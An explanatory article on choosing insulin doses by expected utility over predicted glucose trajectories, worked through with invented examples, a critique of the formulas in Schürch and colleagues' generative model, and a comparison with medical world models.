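# Choosing Treatments by Expected Utility over Predicted Outcomes, and the Risks of Learned Utilities in Medicine

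## The decision problem: choosing an insulin dose under uncertainty

A clinician on an evening ward round has to choose an insulin dose for a patient with diabetes without knowing what the patient's blood glucose will do overnight. Too much insulin can drive glucose dangerously low while the patient sleeps, and too little can leave it high until morning. The standard procedure in decision theory is to list the available doses, predict the possible outcomes of each and their probabilities, score each outcome by how good it would be, and choose the dose with the highest average score, weighted by probability. Researchers have begun to implement this procedure in software, using a statistical model fitted to data from past patients to make the predictions and a formula called a utility function to assign the scores.

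Hospitals often have to choose insulin doses, since one in four hospital patients has diabetes, according to *Management of Hyperglycemia in Hospitalized Adults* (2023), a summary of the Endocrine Society's guidelines in American Family Physician. Harm from too much or too little insulin is also common. In 2017, almost 10,000 inpatients in England and Wales needed rescue treatment for low glucose, and 2,200 developed ketoacidosis, a dangerous result of too little insulin, according to an audit cited in *A multi‐centre qualitative study of experiences of managing diabetes mellitus among adults*.

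### What insulin does, and how each error harms

Insulin is a hormone that moves glucose from the blood into muscle and fat and limits how much the liver releases. People with type 1 diabetes make almost none. People with type 2 respond to it weakly and often make less of it over time. Injected insulin compensates for these deficits, and clinicians classify it by purpose. Slow-acting basal insulin covers the body's needs between meals and overnight. Fast-acting bolus insulin either covers a meal (a prandial dose) or lowers a high glucose reading (a correction dose). The American Diabetes Association's *Diabetes Care in the Hospital* (2024), the hospital chapter of its yearly standards, recommends basal, prandial and correction insulin for most ward patients who eat adequately.

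Laboratories report glucose in milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL) or millimoles per litre (mmol/L), and 1 mmol/L equals 18 mg/dL. For ward patients, the association recommends a goal of 100–180 mg/dL (5.6–10.0 mmol/L). It recommends starting or intensifying treatment when readings reach 180 mg/dL twice within 24 hours, a threshold it kept in its 2026 standards, according to NEJM Clinician. Hypoglycaemia, or low glucose, begins below 70 mg/dL (3.9 mmol/L). Below 54 mg/dL (3.0 mmol/L), symptoms of the brain's lack of glucose typically begin. The most serious grade covers any episode, at any glucose level, in which the patient's mental or physical state deteriorates so far that they need someone else's help. The association counts hospital readings above 140 mg/dL as hyperglycaemia, or high glucose, but much dosing research uses a threshold of 180 mg/dL.

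Low glucose usually does harm sooner than high glucose. The brain burns glucose continuously and stores very little, so a severe low can cause confusion, seizures or unconsciousness within minutes to hours, and sometimes lasting injury or a disturbed heart rhythm. High glucose mostly damages the eyes, kidneys, nerves and arteries over years. Some of the harm may come sooner in hospital. *Improving the Clinical Interpretability of Inpatient Blood Glucose Monitoring* lists infection, slow wound healing and longer stays among the risks that accompany hyperglycaemia, but sicker patients also tend to have higher glucose, so glucose does not account for all of that harm.

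Too little insulin usually does its harm slowly, but the main exception, ketoacidosis, can kill within days. When insulin is nearly absent, the body burns fat instead of glucose and produces ketones, which make the blood acidic. The danger comes from the lack of insulin and is only loosely related to the glucose level; the American Diabetes Association describes cases with glucose below 200 mg/dL. Patients with type 1 diabetes therefore need basal insulin even when they eat nothing, and a scoring rule based on glucose alone can miss the danger of withholding it.

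Tonight's basal dose is hard to choose because it works for hours while the patient isn't eating and usually isn't having their glucose measured. The dose may prove too high if the patient vomits dinner, if a doctor has cut a steroid that was raising glucose, or if failing kidneys clear insulin slowly. In one hospital study that the association cites, episodes of glucose under 50 mg/dL peaked between midnight and 6 a.m., and 78% of the patients who had them were on basal insulin. Staff recognised the episodes but did not change the basal dose before the next injection for three quarters of these patients.

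### Expected utility

An *outcome* is one way the night could go. A *utility function* gives each outcome a number, higher for outcomes that are preferred. The *context* is everything known about the patient when the decision is due: past readings, past doses, meals, age and so on. For each candidate dose, the *conditional expected utility* is the average utility of the predicted outcomes, with each weighted by its probability given that dose and that context:

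expected utility of a dose = sum over outcomes of (probability of the outcome × utility of the outcome)

Suppose the patient's usual basal dose is 20 units, and the clinician is considering 15. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume the night can end in only three ways, with probabilities invented for this example.

| Dose | Falls below 54 mg/dL (utility 0) | Stays between 54 and 180 (utility 1) | Runs above 180 (utility 0.8) | Expected utility |
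|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 units | 10% | 80% | 10% | 0.88 |
| 15 units | 2% | 68% | 30% | 0.92 |

The smaller dose has the higher expected utility, although it keeps the patient in range less often. This result depends on giving a high night a utility of 0.8. The two doses tie at 0.6, and below that the 20-unit dose is better. At 0.5, for example, the 20-unit dose has an expected utility of 0.85, compared with 0.83 for the smaller dose.

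Clinicians face this trade-off in practice. According to the *Management of Hyperglycemia in Hospitalized Adults* summary, correction insulin alone leads to slightly higher average glucose than basal and bolus insulin together, but may cause fewer episodes of low glucose. The American Diabetes Association nonetheless discourages correction-only treatment for most patients, citing a trial in surgical patients in which basal-bolus treatment improved glucose control and reduced complications.

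The usual argument for averaging over possible outcomes, rather than, say, avoiding the worst case, is a theorem that the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. It concerns preferences among gambles with known probabilities and rests on four axioms. A person can compare any two gambles (completeness). If she prefers A to B and B to C, she prefers A to C (transitivity). No outcome is so bad that even a tiny chance of it always outweighs a real gain (continuity). If she prefers A to B, she still does when both are mixed with the same chance of a third gamble (independence). Anyone whose preferences satisfy all four axioms chooses as if maximising the expected value of some utility function, which is fixed except for its zero point and unit.

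The theorem also gives the numbers a meaning. If a low night is 0 and an in-range night is 1, assigning 0.8 to a high night means being indifferent between a certain high night and a gamble with a 20% chance of a low night and an 80% chance of an in-range one. Many clinicians would probably find 0.8 too small on that reading. Someone who would accept at most a 5% chance of a low night to avoid a certain high one should assign 0.95. Ranking the three nights correctly is not enough to choose a dose, because 0.5, 0.8 and 0.95 all give the same ranking but lead to two different doses.

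*Rational decision making in medicine* claims that expected utility theory is the only known theory of choice to satisfy all the mathematical axioms of rational decision-making. For these four axioms, that is nearly true by construction, because obeying them is equivalent to maximising expected utility. Whether a reasonable patient must accept them is an open question. Fujii and Osaki (2018), in *Regret-sensitive treatment decisions*, cite the economist Maurice Allais and the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky in noting that real choices often contradict the theory. Such findings count against the theory as a description of how people choose, but less clearly as advice on how they should choose.

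Accepting the axioms does not determine a particular utility function. The axioms also do not specify whether the clinician's preferences or the patient's should count, and they take the probabilities as given. The theorem therefore does not justify using an engineer's glucose score as the utility function until someone shows that the score matches what the patient would choose among real risks.

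### From Ledley and Lusted to the treatment threshold

Medicine took up these ideas in 1959, when Ledley and Lusted proposed in *Reasoning foundations of medical diagnosis*, published in *Science*, that symbolic logic, probability and value theory could clarify how physicians reason. Later textbooks teach the version that Pauker and Kassirer published in 1975, called the treatment threshold. The threshold is the probability of disease above which treating is better than not treating, so finding it is a narrower problem than choosing tonight's dose.

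Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, restate the derivation. There are four possible results, since the patient is sick or healthy and gets the treatment or does not. The net benefit *B* is how much better off a sick patient is with treatment than without it. The net harm *H* is how much worse off a healthy patient is with treatment than without it. If *p* is the probability of disease, treating gains *p* × *B* on average and costs (1 − *p*) × *H*. The two balance at the threshold

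*Pt* = 1 / (1 + *B*/*H*)

and above it the clinician should treat.

Fujii and Osaki give the example of a patient whose cold symptoms could be pneumonia. They set the utility of being healthy and untreated at 1, healthy and treated at 0.8, sick and treated at 0.45, and sick and untreated at 0. So *B* is 0.45, *H* is 0.2, and the threshold is about 0.31. At a 25% probability of pneumonia, the expected utility is 0.7125 with treatment and 0.75 without, so the patient should wait. Fujii and Osaki then assume the patient would also regret finding out that the other choice would have been better. If that regret is strong enough, the patient should seek treatment even at 25%.

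Pauker and Kassirer added the option of testing first in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), with one threshold between waiting and testing and another between testing and treating outright. Health economists use such decision analysis widely, but it "has not reached the patient bedside", according to *Medical decision analysis for personalized oncology at the patient bedside*. One explanation, from Djulbegovic and colleagues, is that the calculated thresholds look implausibly far from those that physicians act on. Nixon, Momotaz and colleagues (2024), in *From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical decision making*, instead blame the need to put numbers on four harms. They start from the probability of disease and ask how many times worse failing to treat must be than treating needlessly to justify treatment. Clinicians can often judge whether that ratio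 is absurd even when they cannot quantify either harm. At a 20% probability of disease, the ratio must be at least four. At 6%, their estimate for a woman with bacteria in her urine but no symptoms, it must be about sixteen.

### When the outcome is a whole night of glucose

The insulin patient already has a diagnosis, so no probability of disease remains to compare with a threshold. What is uncertain is the course that follows. Djulbegovic and colleagues go part of the way towards this situation with a formula for patients whose condition is certain but whose next bad event is not, such as a new blood clot in someone who has had one before. Treatment is worthwhile when the untreated risk of the event exceeds

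relative value of harm × (rate of treatment harm / relative risk reduction)

If an anticoagulant prevents 80% of clots and causes serious bleeding in 2% of patients, and a bleed is as bad as a clot, the threshold for treatment is a 2.5% risk of a clot. For a patient who thinks a bleed is twice as bad, it is 5%. The formula separates two predicted quantities, the bleeding rate and the risk reduction, from how bad a bleed is relative to a clot, which depends only on the patient's values.

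Glucose takes a value at every moment, so the outcome of a dose is an *outcome trajectory*, the sequence of values over, say, the next 24 hours, rather than a single yes-or-no event like a clot. Schürch, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Generating Personalized Insulin Treatments Strategies with Deep Conditional Generative Time Series Models*, model hospital insulin treatment this way, using data from 2,621 patients of a university hospital. Their model generates many possible glucose trajectories for a proposed course of basal and bolus doses, and a utility function scores each one.

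A system has to score each predicted glucose trajectory and then average the scores, because averaging the trajectories first can hide a low. If glucose at 3 a.m. is 50 mg/dL in half of the predicted nights and 190 mg/dL in the other half, the average is 120 mg/dL, which looks ideal but occurs in none of them.

Unlike in the four-result problem, the utility also has to rank whole curves. This means deciding, for example, whether an hour at 50 is worse than four hours at 65, and whether a low at 3 a.m., when nobody is watching, counts for more than one at noon. The simplest approach, which Schürch and colleagues write down, scores each time point separately and adds up the scores, optionally giving later hours less weight. This sum ignores how bad hours cluster. Suppose one dose leaves a patient below 54 for eight hours on one night in ten, and another does so for a single hour on eight nights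 in ten. Each produces 0.8 low hours per night on average, so if all lows are equally deep and all hours count equally, the low hours reduce the expected utility of both doses by the same amount. One reason the difference matters is that a severe low weakens the body's defences against the next one.

*Characterizing Decision-Analysis Performances of Risk Prediction Models Using ADAPT Curves* notes that when the only choices are to treat or wait, an analysis with four utilities is exactly equivalent to one with a single threshold probability. Utilities over trajectories have no summary this compact. Every part of the utility function that a predicted curve passes through can affect the dose, and few people have settled views on all of it.

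The data are also sparser. Schürch and colleagues had only three or four glucose readings a day for a typical patient, and infrequent records of carbohydrates. They drew straight lines between readings to obtain hourly histories. If a patient measured 170 at bedtime and 150 at breakfast, the hourly history shows a steady decline overnight, even if glucose dropped sharply at 3 a.m. and recovered.

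### Prediction error and utility error

A recommended dose can be wrong because of *prediction error*, meaning the forecast probabilities do not match what would happen to this patient on this dose. It can also be wrong because of *utility error*, meaning the scores given to outcomes do not match what is good for the patient, or what the patient would want.

People can check a model's forecasts against recorded outcomes. The model is *calibrated* if, among patients to whom it gives a 10% chance of a low, about 10% have one. But this check covers only the doses that patients received. A dosing system needs an *interventional prediction*, a forecast of what would happen if this patient got a given dose. Patients who got more insulin in the past usually got it because their glucose was already high, so their records can mislead about the effect of the dose. People can't detect utility error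 from glucose readings, since a model could forecast every reading correctly and still choose badly. They have to ask patients or follow their health beyond glucose.

Whether a mistake counts as a prediction error or a utility error depends on what one calls the outcome, as the history of tight glucose control in intensive care shows. The American Diabetes Association reports that Van den Berghe and colleagues cut deaths by 40% in a surgical unit by aiming for 80–110 mg/dL instead of 180–215. Later multicentre trials, of which NICE-SUGAR is the best known, compared the same tight target with 140–180 mg/dL. Mortality was higher under tight control, at 27.5% against 25%, and hypoglycaemia was 10 to 15 times as common. Someone who had scored patients by how close their glucose came to normal made a utility error, because glucose fell as predicted but more patients died. If they had scored survival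 directly, their mistake was a prediction error, because they assumed that a result from surgical patients, with a much looser comparison target, would hold for intensive care in general. For systems that predict and score glucose, it is natural to treat the glucose curve as the outcome. Any assumption about how the curve relates to the patient's health is then part of the utility, which makes it a *proxy utility*, a stand-in for health that can diverge from it.

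A system can also make both errors and still recommend the right dose. If the true risk of a low on 20 units in the invented table is 4%, with 86% of nights in range, and a high night is worth 0.8, then 20 units is the right choice, with an expected utility of 0.94 against 0.92. A system that puts the risk at 10% and undervalues a high night at 0.5 also recommends 20 units. If its designers correct only the utility, it will recommend 15 units, the worse dose.

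## The objective: how predicted trajectories are turned into a chosen treatment

To choose a dose, a system needs a forecast, a utility function, and a rule for which treatments to consider and how to compare them. Schürch and colleagues describe three rules for dosing insulin in hospital. The direct approach copies what clinicians usually did. The indirect approach searches all possible treatments for the one with the highest expected utility. The joint approach, which they propose, searches only among treatments that a clinician might plausibly have given.

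### Context, treatment and outcome

In their notation, *c* is the context, *x* the treatment and *y* the outcome trajectory. For a 24-hour window in hourly steps, *y* is a list of 24 glucose values. The treatment *x* is a list of 48 insulin doses, one basal and one bolus for each hour, and nearly all of them are zero.

The context includes the patient's past glucose readings, insulin doses and carbohydrate intake, along with facts that don't change. It also includes the carbohydrates the patient will eat over the next 24 hours. Nobody knows these at bedtime, so a working system would have to use planned meals instead, and its forecast could be wrong whenever a patient skipped one.

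The model learns two probability distributions from past patients' records. The first, *p*(*x* | *c*), is the probability that a patient with context *c* gets treatment *x*. The other, *p*(*y* | *x*, *c*), is the probability of trajectory *y* given that treatment and context. Multiplying them gives the joint distribution, which covers both what clinicians do and what happens next:

*p*(*y*, *x* | *c*) = *p*(*y* | *x*, *c*) × *p*(*x* | *c*)

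Experts specify the utility *u*(*y*), so it does not come from the data. Schürch and colleagues describe its shape for glucose but give no formula. It is highest when glucose stays within a target band, and they call low glucose "very dangerous" and high glucose "very undesired".

### Copying, searching everywhere, and searching among plausible treatments

The direct approach takes the likeliest treatment:

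chosen treatment = argmax over *x* of *p*(*x* | *c*)

where "argmax" means the *x* that makes the expression largest. This rule involves no outcome forecast and no utility, so errors in those cannot affect it. But it repeats whatever clinicians did, including their mistakes. In the hospital study of overnight lows, staff left the basal dose unchanged for three quarters of the patients, and a model trained on such records would learn that the likeliest dose after a severe low is the same dose again.

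The indirect approach starts from the conditional expected utility:

*EU*(*x*, *c*) = ∫ *p*(*y* | *x*, *c*) *u*(*y*) d*y*

chosen treatment = argmax over all *x* of *EU*(*x*, *c*)

The integral works like a sum over outcomes. This rule can improve on past practice because it chooses treatments by their predicted results. Schürch and colleagues reject it for two reasons. First, it searches over every list of 48 numbers, most of which are not treatments anyone would give. Taken literally, the set includes 300 units at 3 a.m. and even negative doses. Second, the forecasts are inaccurate for treatments unlike those in the data. Basal injections in their hospital were mostly between 2 and 20 units, so a forecast for 60 units is an extrapolation. If that forecast is too favourable, the search may select the dose because of the error.

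Designers could rule out such treatments by hand, for instance with a maximum dose. Schürch and colleagues wanted to avoid hand-written limits, so their joint approach uses the records to decide what is plausible. The system draws *M* candidate treatments at random from *p*(*x* | *c*), estimates the expected utility of each, and takes the best:

chosen treatment = argmax over *x*₁, …, *x*ₘ of *EU*(*x*, *c*), with each candidate drawn from *p*(*x* | *c*)

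Most candidates then lie within the support of the data, the range of treatments that the records contain for similar patients. The system can still choose an uncommon treatment if some clinicians used it. Suppose the basal dose changes in a quarter of the draws, as it did for a quarter of the patients in the study of overnight lows. Ten draws then include at least one changed dose 94% of the time, and the system can choose that dose if it has the highest expected utility. A good treatment that no clinician tried will rarely or never appear among the candidates.

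Sampling whole courses of treatment also has an advantage over adjusting one number at a time, because clinicians tend to change several parts of a treatment together. *Medical world models in healthcare* (Fan, Cong and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit of 945,707 patient-hours of intensive care in which some components of treatment always occurred together. Editing a single ventilator setting changed the model's prediction less than substituting the complete settings of a comparable patient.

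The number of candidates determines how cautious the joint approach is. With one candidate, the system draws a treatment at random from past practice. With very many, the candidates start to include unusual treatments, and the search becomes more like the indirect approach. Suppose one draw in 1,000 is an overdose that the model wrongly predicts will have the best outcome. The system will choose the overdose whenever it is a candidate, which happens in 1% of searches with 10 candidates and 63% of searches with 1,000. CaMeWM, a system for planning tumour treatment that Fan and colleagues describe, uses a stricter filter. It considers a treatment only if the records contain clinically comparable patients who received it.

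Schürch and colleagues did not run an experiment comparing the three approaches. Their argument against unlimited search is strong, but it doesn't show how well random draws from past practice would work instead. The forecast for even a common dose can be misleading if clinicians gave it mainly to sicker patients.

### Averaging the scores

The integral in the expected utility has no convenient solution for realistic glucose trajectories, so Schürch and colleagues estimate it by Monte Carlo sampling, which means averaging over random draws. For each candidate treatment, the model generates *S* possible trajectories, the utility function scores each one, and the system averages the scores:

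estimated *EU*(*x*, *c*) = (1/*S*) × [*u*(*y*₁) + *u*(*y*₂) + … + *u*(*y*ₛ)]

Scoring the average glucose instead can reverse the choice between two doses. In an invented example with one glucose value per trajectory, a clinician is choosing between 4 and 8 units, and the model generates four equally likely values for each dose. The utility is −8 below 70 mg/dL, +1 from 70 to 180, and −1 above 180.

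| Dose | Predicted glucose (mg/dL) | Average glucose | Score of the average | Individual scores | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 units | 170, 190, 210, 230 | 200 | −1 | +1, −1, −1, −1 | −0.5 |
| 8 units | 50, 90, 130, 170 | 110 | +1 | −8, +1, +1, +1 | −1.25 |

The 8-unit dose scores higher if the predicted glucose values are averaged before scoring, because their average, 110 mg/dL, is in range. But one of the four predicted values after 8 units is a dangerous low, so the 4-unit dose scores higher if each value is scored first and the scores are then averaged.

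The recommendation depends on both the utility and the forecast. If a low scored −5 instead of −8, the two doses would tie, and with any milder penalty 8 units would be better. With the penalty kept at −8 and every other value after 8 units in range, the doses tie when the probability of a low is one in six. If the true probability is 10%, 8 units is the better dose, with an expected utility of 0.1. A clinician who disagrees with the recommendation of 4 units may think that the model overestimates the risk of a low, or that the utility penalizes a low too heavily. Follow-up readings can help resolve only the disagreement about risk.

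Sampling adds its own error, which matters most for rare disasters. Suppose designers give a seizure a utility of −100 and a dose carries a 1% chance of one. That risk should lower the dose's expected utility by about 1, which is more than the gap between the two doses in the table. But 37% of samples of 100 trajectories contain no seizure, so the estimate doesn't fall at all. Choosing the treatment with the highest estimate then favours treatments whose disasters the sample missed. In *Medical world models*, a review of systems that simulate patients, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) therefore want researchers to check whether rare but consequential outcomes still appear in the simulated futures. Drawing more trajectories reduces the sampling error, and Schürch and colleagues note that an exact calculation can replace sampling for some simple forecasts and utilities. Neither method corrects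 the error if the model gives the seizure the wrong probability.

### What the forecast has to contain

Averaging scores is useful only if the generated trajectories vary in the right way. Schürch and colleagues use a transformer, the type of neural network behind large language models, and describe three ways to generate random trajectories with it.

Their baseline draws each hour's glucose from a normal distribution. The mean depends on the dose and the context, but the width, as they write the formula, is fixed. In the invented example, predicted glucose spans 60 mg/dL after 4 units and 120 mg/dL after 8, so a forecast with one fixed width cannot reproduce both. It would understate the risk of low glucose after 8 units, overstate the spread after 4, or do some of each.

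The baseline has a similar problem because it draws insulin doses from a Poisson distribution, a standard formula for counts. Suppose half of a group of similar patients got 10 units at 6 p.m. and the other half got none. A Poisson distribution fitted to these doses has an average of 5 units and produces 0 units in 0.7% of draws and 10 units in 1.8%, so most of the "plausible" candidates are doses that none of these patients received.

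Schürch and colleagues say that these simple distributions are too restrictive for real hospital data, and they describe two richer versions. The latent-variable version draws a random summary of the patient's history, then generates doses and glucose from it. Different summaries can lead to different doses, so this version can represent a group in which some patients get 10 units and others none. The autoregressive version generates one hour at a time and adds each simulated value to the history before generating the next, so a simulated low at 2 a.m. can affect the value at 3 a.m. They planned to compare the three versions but did not report a comparison.

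### Scoring many hours and several outcomes

For a whole trajectory, Schürch and colleagues write the sum of hourly scores as

*u*(*y*) = Σ *γ*ᵗ *u*(*y*ₜ)

Here *y*ₜ is glucose at hour *t*, and *γ* is a number between 0 and 1 that can give later hours less weight. They then assume that glucose values at different hours are statistically independent and show that the expected utility becomes a sum of hourly expected utilities:

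*EU* = Σ *γ*ᵗ *EU*ₜ

The assumption is unnecessary because the average of a sum always equals the sum of the averages. With this utility, the expected score of a dose therefore depends only on the distribution of glucose at each hour, however strongly glucose levels at different hours are related.

The sum therefore doesn't depend on how low hours cluster. If a dose gives a 10% chance of a low in each of eight overnight hours, and all lows are equally deep, its score is the same whether the lows occur independently from hour to hour or always come together as one eight-hour low.

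Designers can fix this by scoring the whole trajectory, for example with an extra penalty for every low that lasts more than two hours. The Monte Carlo formula can stay the same because it already scores complete trajectories. But the model then has to predict the duration of lows accurately. The baseline version draws each hour's value independently given the treatment and context, so with a 10% hourly risk it would generate an eight-hour low about once in 100 million nights. This error doesn't affect the expected value of an hourly sum, but it does distort the expected penalty for long lows.

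The discount *γ* also needs care. If it is 0.9 per hour and the forecast starts at midnight, a low at 3 a.m. counts six times as much as an equally deep one at 8 p.m. Later hours may deserve less weight because forecasts for them are less certain and staff have more time to intervene, but neither reason makes the evening low less harmful to the patient. Using the discount to express doubt about the forecast mixes prediction error into the utility, where it is hard to find and correct.

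For patients with more than one outcome, such as glucose control and a side effect, Schürch and colleagues propose multiplying the utilities, with a weight *α* for each outcome:

*u*(*y*) = *α*₁*u*(*y*₁) × *α*₂*u*(*y*₂) × …

These weights cannot make one outcome matter more than another, because they multiply into a single constant that applies to every treatment. As long as that constant is positive, changing the weights never changes the choice. Suppose treatment A scores 0.9 for glucose and 0.5 for side effects, while treatment B scores 0.6 and 0.8. The products are 0.45 and 0.48, so B is chosen. Doubling the weight on glucose gives 0.90 and 0.96, and B is still chosen. If the weight were an exponent instead, an exponent of 2 on glucose would give 0.9² × 0.5 = 0.405 for A and 0.6² × 0.8 = 0.288 for B, so A would be chosen. A weighted sum would also let designers trade one outcome against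 the other.

Multiplication also fails when scores can be negative. A dangerous low scored at −8 and a bad side effect scored at −1 multiply to +8, so two harms together count as a benefit. Designers would have to shift the utility scores in the insulin example above zero before using this formula, and because the scores are multiplied, the size of that shift can change which treatment is chosen.

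### Training the treatment model to raise the score

Drawing candidates from past practice wastes effort if most of them are poor. Schürch and colleagues suggest retraining *p*(*x* | *c*) to maximise the average expected utility of the treatments drawn from it. The system would then recommend the treatment that the retrained distribution makes most likely.

Without any restriction, the best distribution puts all its probability on the treatment with the highest expected utility. The indirect approach would choose the same treatment, with the same risk of an extreme dose and an unreliable forecast. The outcome model also has to stay fixed during this training. Otherwise the system could raise the score by making its forecasts of the nights more favorable instead of choosing better doses.

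Schürch and colleagues also give a version that combines the score with how well the model fits the records:

*α* × (expected utility) + (1 − *α*) × (log-likelihood of the records)

The log-likelihood is higher when the model assigns more probability to what clinicians did and what happened to their patients. At *α* = 0 the system only imitates clinicians and predicts outcomes, and at *α* = 1 it only maximizes utility. In between, multiplying every utility score by ten makes the utility term count ten times as much relative to the log-likelihood, though it would change nothing in the direct, indirect or joint approach. Designers therefore have to fix the scale of the utility before they can interpret a value of *α*. When they choose both, they decide how much predicted benefit justifies departing from past practice.

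### Three meanings of "learned utility"

When Schürch and colleagues write of a "learned" expected utility, they mostly mean that the model learned the forecast. The utility is still specified, so more data could improve the predicted probability of a low but would not change the utility assigned to a low.

They also propose something different, a utility over treatments, *u*_π(*x*), whose parameters π a neural network would learn. A utility over treatments can make sense, since patients may reasonably prefer two injections to five with the same glucose. But the proposed training does not use any information about such preferences. It chooses the parameters that maximise

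average over treatments *x* drawn from *p*(*x* | *c*) of [*u*_π(*x*) × *EU*(*x*, *c*)]

which is the objective that the learned utility belongs to. If this average is positive, multiplying *u*_π by ten makes it ten times larger, and nothing in the formula stops training from doing so again and again.

When scores are negative, a worse treatment can contribute more to the objective than a better one. In the dose example, the expected utilities are −0.5 for 4 units and −1.25 for 8. If the two doses are equally likely and *u*_π is −1,000 for both, the objective is +875, and more of it comes from the 8-unit dose.

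Keeping *u*_π between 0 and 1 stops the growth, but the learned values still don't represent anyone's preferences. Training would give 1 to every treatment with a positive expected utility and 0 to every treatment with a negative one. In the example, both doses get 0. If designers add 1 to every glucose score, 4 units gets 1 and 8 units gets 0. If they add 2, both doses get 1. Adding a constant shouldn't affect an expected-utility choice, because the zero point of a utility is arbitrary, but here it changes what the network learns. Schürch and colleagues call the idea a "pragmatic approach" to generating treatment suggestions and report no test of it.

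A utility can also be learned from people, and only this third kind of learning fits the name *learned utility*. Researchers can fit the utility to patients' choices between hypothetical outcomes, or use inverse reinforcement learning to fit it to clinicians' past decisions. The data come from outside the objective, so they can contradict the fitted utility. If it ranks a night at 200 mg/dL above a night at 60 and patients consistently choose the reverse, researchers can see that the fit is poor. People's choices may still be a bad guide to what is good for them, but they are evidence about preferences, which the other two kinds of learning don't provide.

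### What the hospital data tested

Schürch and colleagues tested only glucose prediction. They repeated the test on 30 random splits of their 2,621 patients' records, using half of the data for training and half for validation each time. They don't state the unit of the errors, but it is almost certainly mmol/L because most of the glucose readings lie between 5 and 15.

| Forecast | Mean absolute error (mmol/L) | In mg/dL |
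|---|---|---|
| Average of all patients at that time | 3.049 | 55 |
| The patient's own past average | 2.671 | 48 |
| Transformer with glucose data only | 1.840 | 33 |
| Transformer with glucose, insulin and carbohydrate data | 1.789 | 32 |

The full model's average error is a third smaller than that of a very simple baseline, which predicts the patient's past average. An error of 32 mg/dL is still large for dosing, since it is the difference between a safe reading of 90 and a low reading of 58.

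The comparison between the two transformers matters more for choosing a treatment. The glucose-only version makes the same forecast whether the patient is about to get no insulin or 40 units, so it would give every dose the same expected utility and could not choose between them. Yet its average error is only about 1 mg/dL larger than the full model's. The full model may still have learned what insulin does. The gain may be small because clinicians set doses partly by glucose, so past glucose already contains some of the same information. Missing meal records may also have limited it. But average error over the treatments patients received doesn't show whether the model can predict how a different dose would change overnight glucose.

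Mean absolute error also measures how far the central forecast is from the reading, but the expected utility of a dose can depend mostly on the small probability of a low reading. Checking the model's calibration would test that probability. Schürch and colleagues planned to assess how reliable the predicted uncertainty was but had not yet reported results.

Another weakness of the overnight forecasts is that the records contain few glucose readings from the hours when the model's advantage over the baselines was greatest. All of the test forecasts began at midnight, and the advantage peaked three to six hours later, but staff usually measured glucose at 7–8 a.m., noon, 6 p.m. and 10 p.m. Patients whose glucose staff did measure at 3 a.m. may also differ from those they left asleep. Fan and colleagues cite a study of 272 common laboratory tests, which found that merely ordering the test was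 significantly associated with survival for 86% of them.

No experiment evaluated the treatments that the joint approach would choose. The planned tests would compare generated treatments with those patients received and train a classifier to tell real samples from generated ones. These tests measure realism, so a system that chose better doses than the clinicians could score worse than one that copied the clinicians' mistakes.

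### The same scheme in medical world models

Since 2025, researchers have increasingly called such systems *medical world models*. In AI research, a world model is a learned simulator that predicts the next state of an environment from its current state and an action. In medicine, the environment is the patient and the action is usually a treatment. Running the simulator step by step, as in the autoregressive version of the insulin model, produces a trajectory.

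Liu and colleagues describe a tumour-treatment system called MeWM that closely resembles the joint approach. One model proposes candidate treatments, another simulates the tumour after each treatment, and a third predicts survival from the simulated tumour so that the system can select a plan. Because the score is a forecast of survival, researchers can check it against how long patients lived, which they cannot do for a specified glucose utility. Deciding whether longer survival is worth a treatment's side effects still requires a judgement about utility.

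The evaluation of MeWM has the same weakness as the tests planned for insulin. *Medical World Model* (2025), which introduced the system, scores its treatment plans by their overlap with "gold actions", the treatments counted as correct. A plan that improved on the reference treatment would lose points, while the direct approach is designed to agree with the reference. *CLARITY* (2025) presents a related system for brain tumours and reports an F1-score of 57.1% for treatment exploration on one dataset, compared with 43.6% for a re-implemented version of MeWM. The F1-score balances wrong inclusions against omissions. Fan and colleagues note that CLARITY has no prospective evidence of benefit to patients.

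*Beyond Generative AI* (Qazi, Nadeem and Yaqub, 2025) proposed a scale for what such systems can do, which *World Models* (2026), a general survey, also describes. A level 1 system predicts how a patient will develop. A level 2 system does so for a specified treatment, a level 3 system compares alternative treatments, and a level 4 system plans. Qazi and colleagues found that most systems were at levels 1 and 2, and that researchers outside robotics rarely define a treatment precisely, with units, timing and safety limits.

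Fan and colleagues screened 1,455 records and found 14 studies that met their strict definition of a medical world model. They keep the four levels but separate what a system can do from the evidence that it does it well. For level 2, they require evidence that predictions change in the right direction and by the right amount when the treatment changes. They note that accuracy on observed treatments does not provide this evidence. The insulin model's objective belongs at level 3 or 4, but by this standard its error figures do not yet support even a level 2 claim. For level 3, Fan and colleagues ask for several checks, including comparisons with randomised evidence, and for level 4 they ask for staged trials on patients.

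Like the insulin objective, their general formula for planning maximises a discounted sum of expected scores. It also adds a *chance constraint*, which excludes any treatment whose predicted probability of a bad event exceeds a set limit. If the limit for glucose below 70 mg/dL is 10%, the 8-unit dose in the example is excluded because its predicted risk is 25%, however high the utility assigned to the in-range nights.

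Fan and colleagues apply the constraint to each time step separately. A limit of 1% per hour therefore allows a low on 21% of days if the hours are independent, and on up to 24% if no day has more than one low. Designers who want to limit the risk for the whole day have to apply the constraint to the whole trajectory.

The probability in the constraint also comes from the model. Fan and colleagues warn that a planner tends to select actions where the model is "wrong but optimistic", and that any guarantee is only as reliable as the model's calibration there. If the model estimates a 5% risk of a low after 8 units but the true risk is 25%, the dose is wrongly allowed under the 10% limit.

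## Writing a utility for an outcome that is dangerous when low and undesirable when high

Most clinicians would rather see a glucose of 200 mg/dL overnight than one of 50, but a utility function has to specify how much worse 50 is. The choice between the two doses in the earlier example can depend on that difference. The predicted readings there were 170, 190, 210 and 230 mg/dL after 4 units, and 50, 90, 130 and 170 after 8 units. Researchers have published many formulas for scoring such readings, and they don't all lead to the same dose.

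### The break-even penalty

In the earlier example, an in-range reading scored +1, a high −1 and a low −8, and the two doses tied when a low scored −5 instead. A ratio expresses the same tie without depending on the scale of the scores. Moving from 4 to 8 units lowers the probability of a high by 75 percentage points and raises the probability of a low by 25. The larger dose is therefore better when

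(loss from a low) / (loss from a high) < (fall in probability of a high) / (rise in probability of a low) = 0.75 / 0.25 = 3

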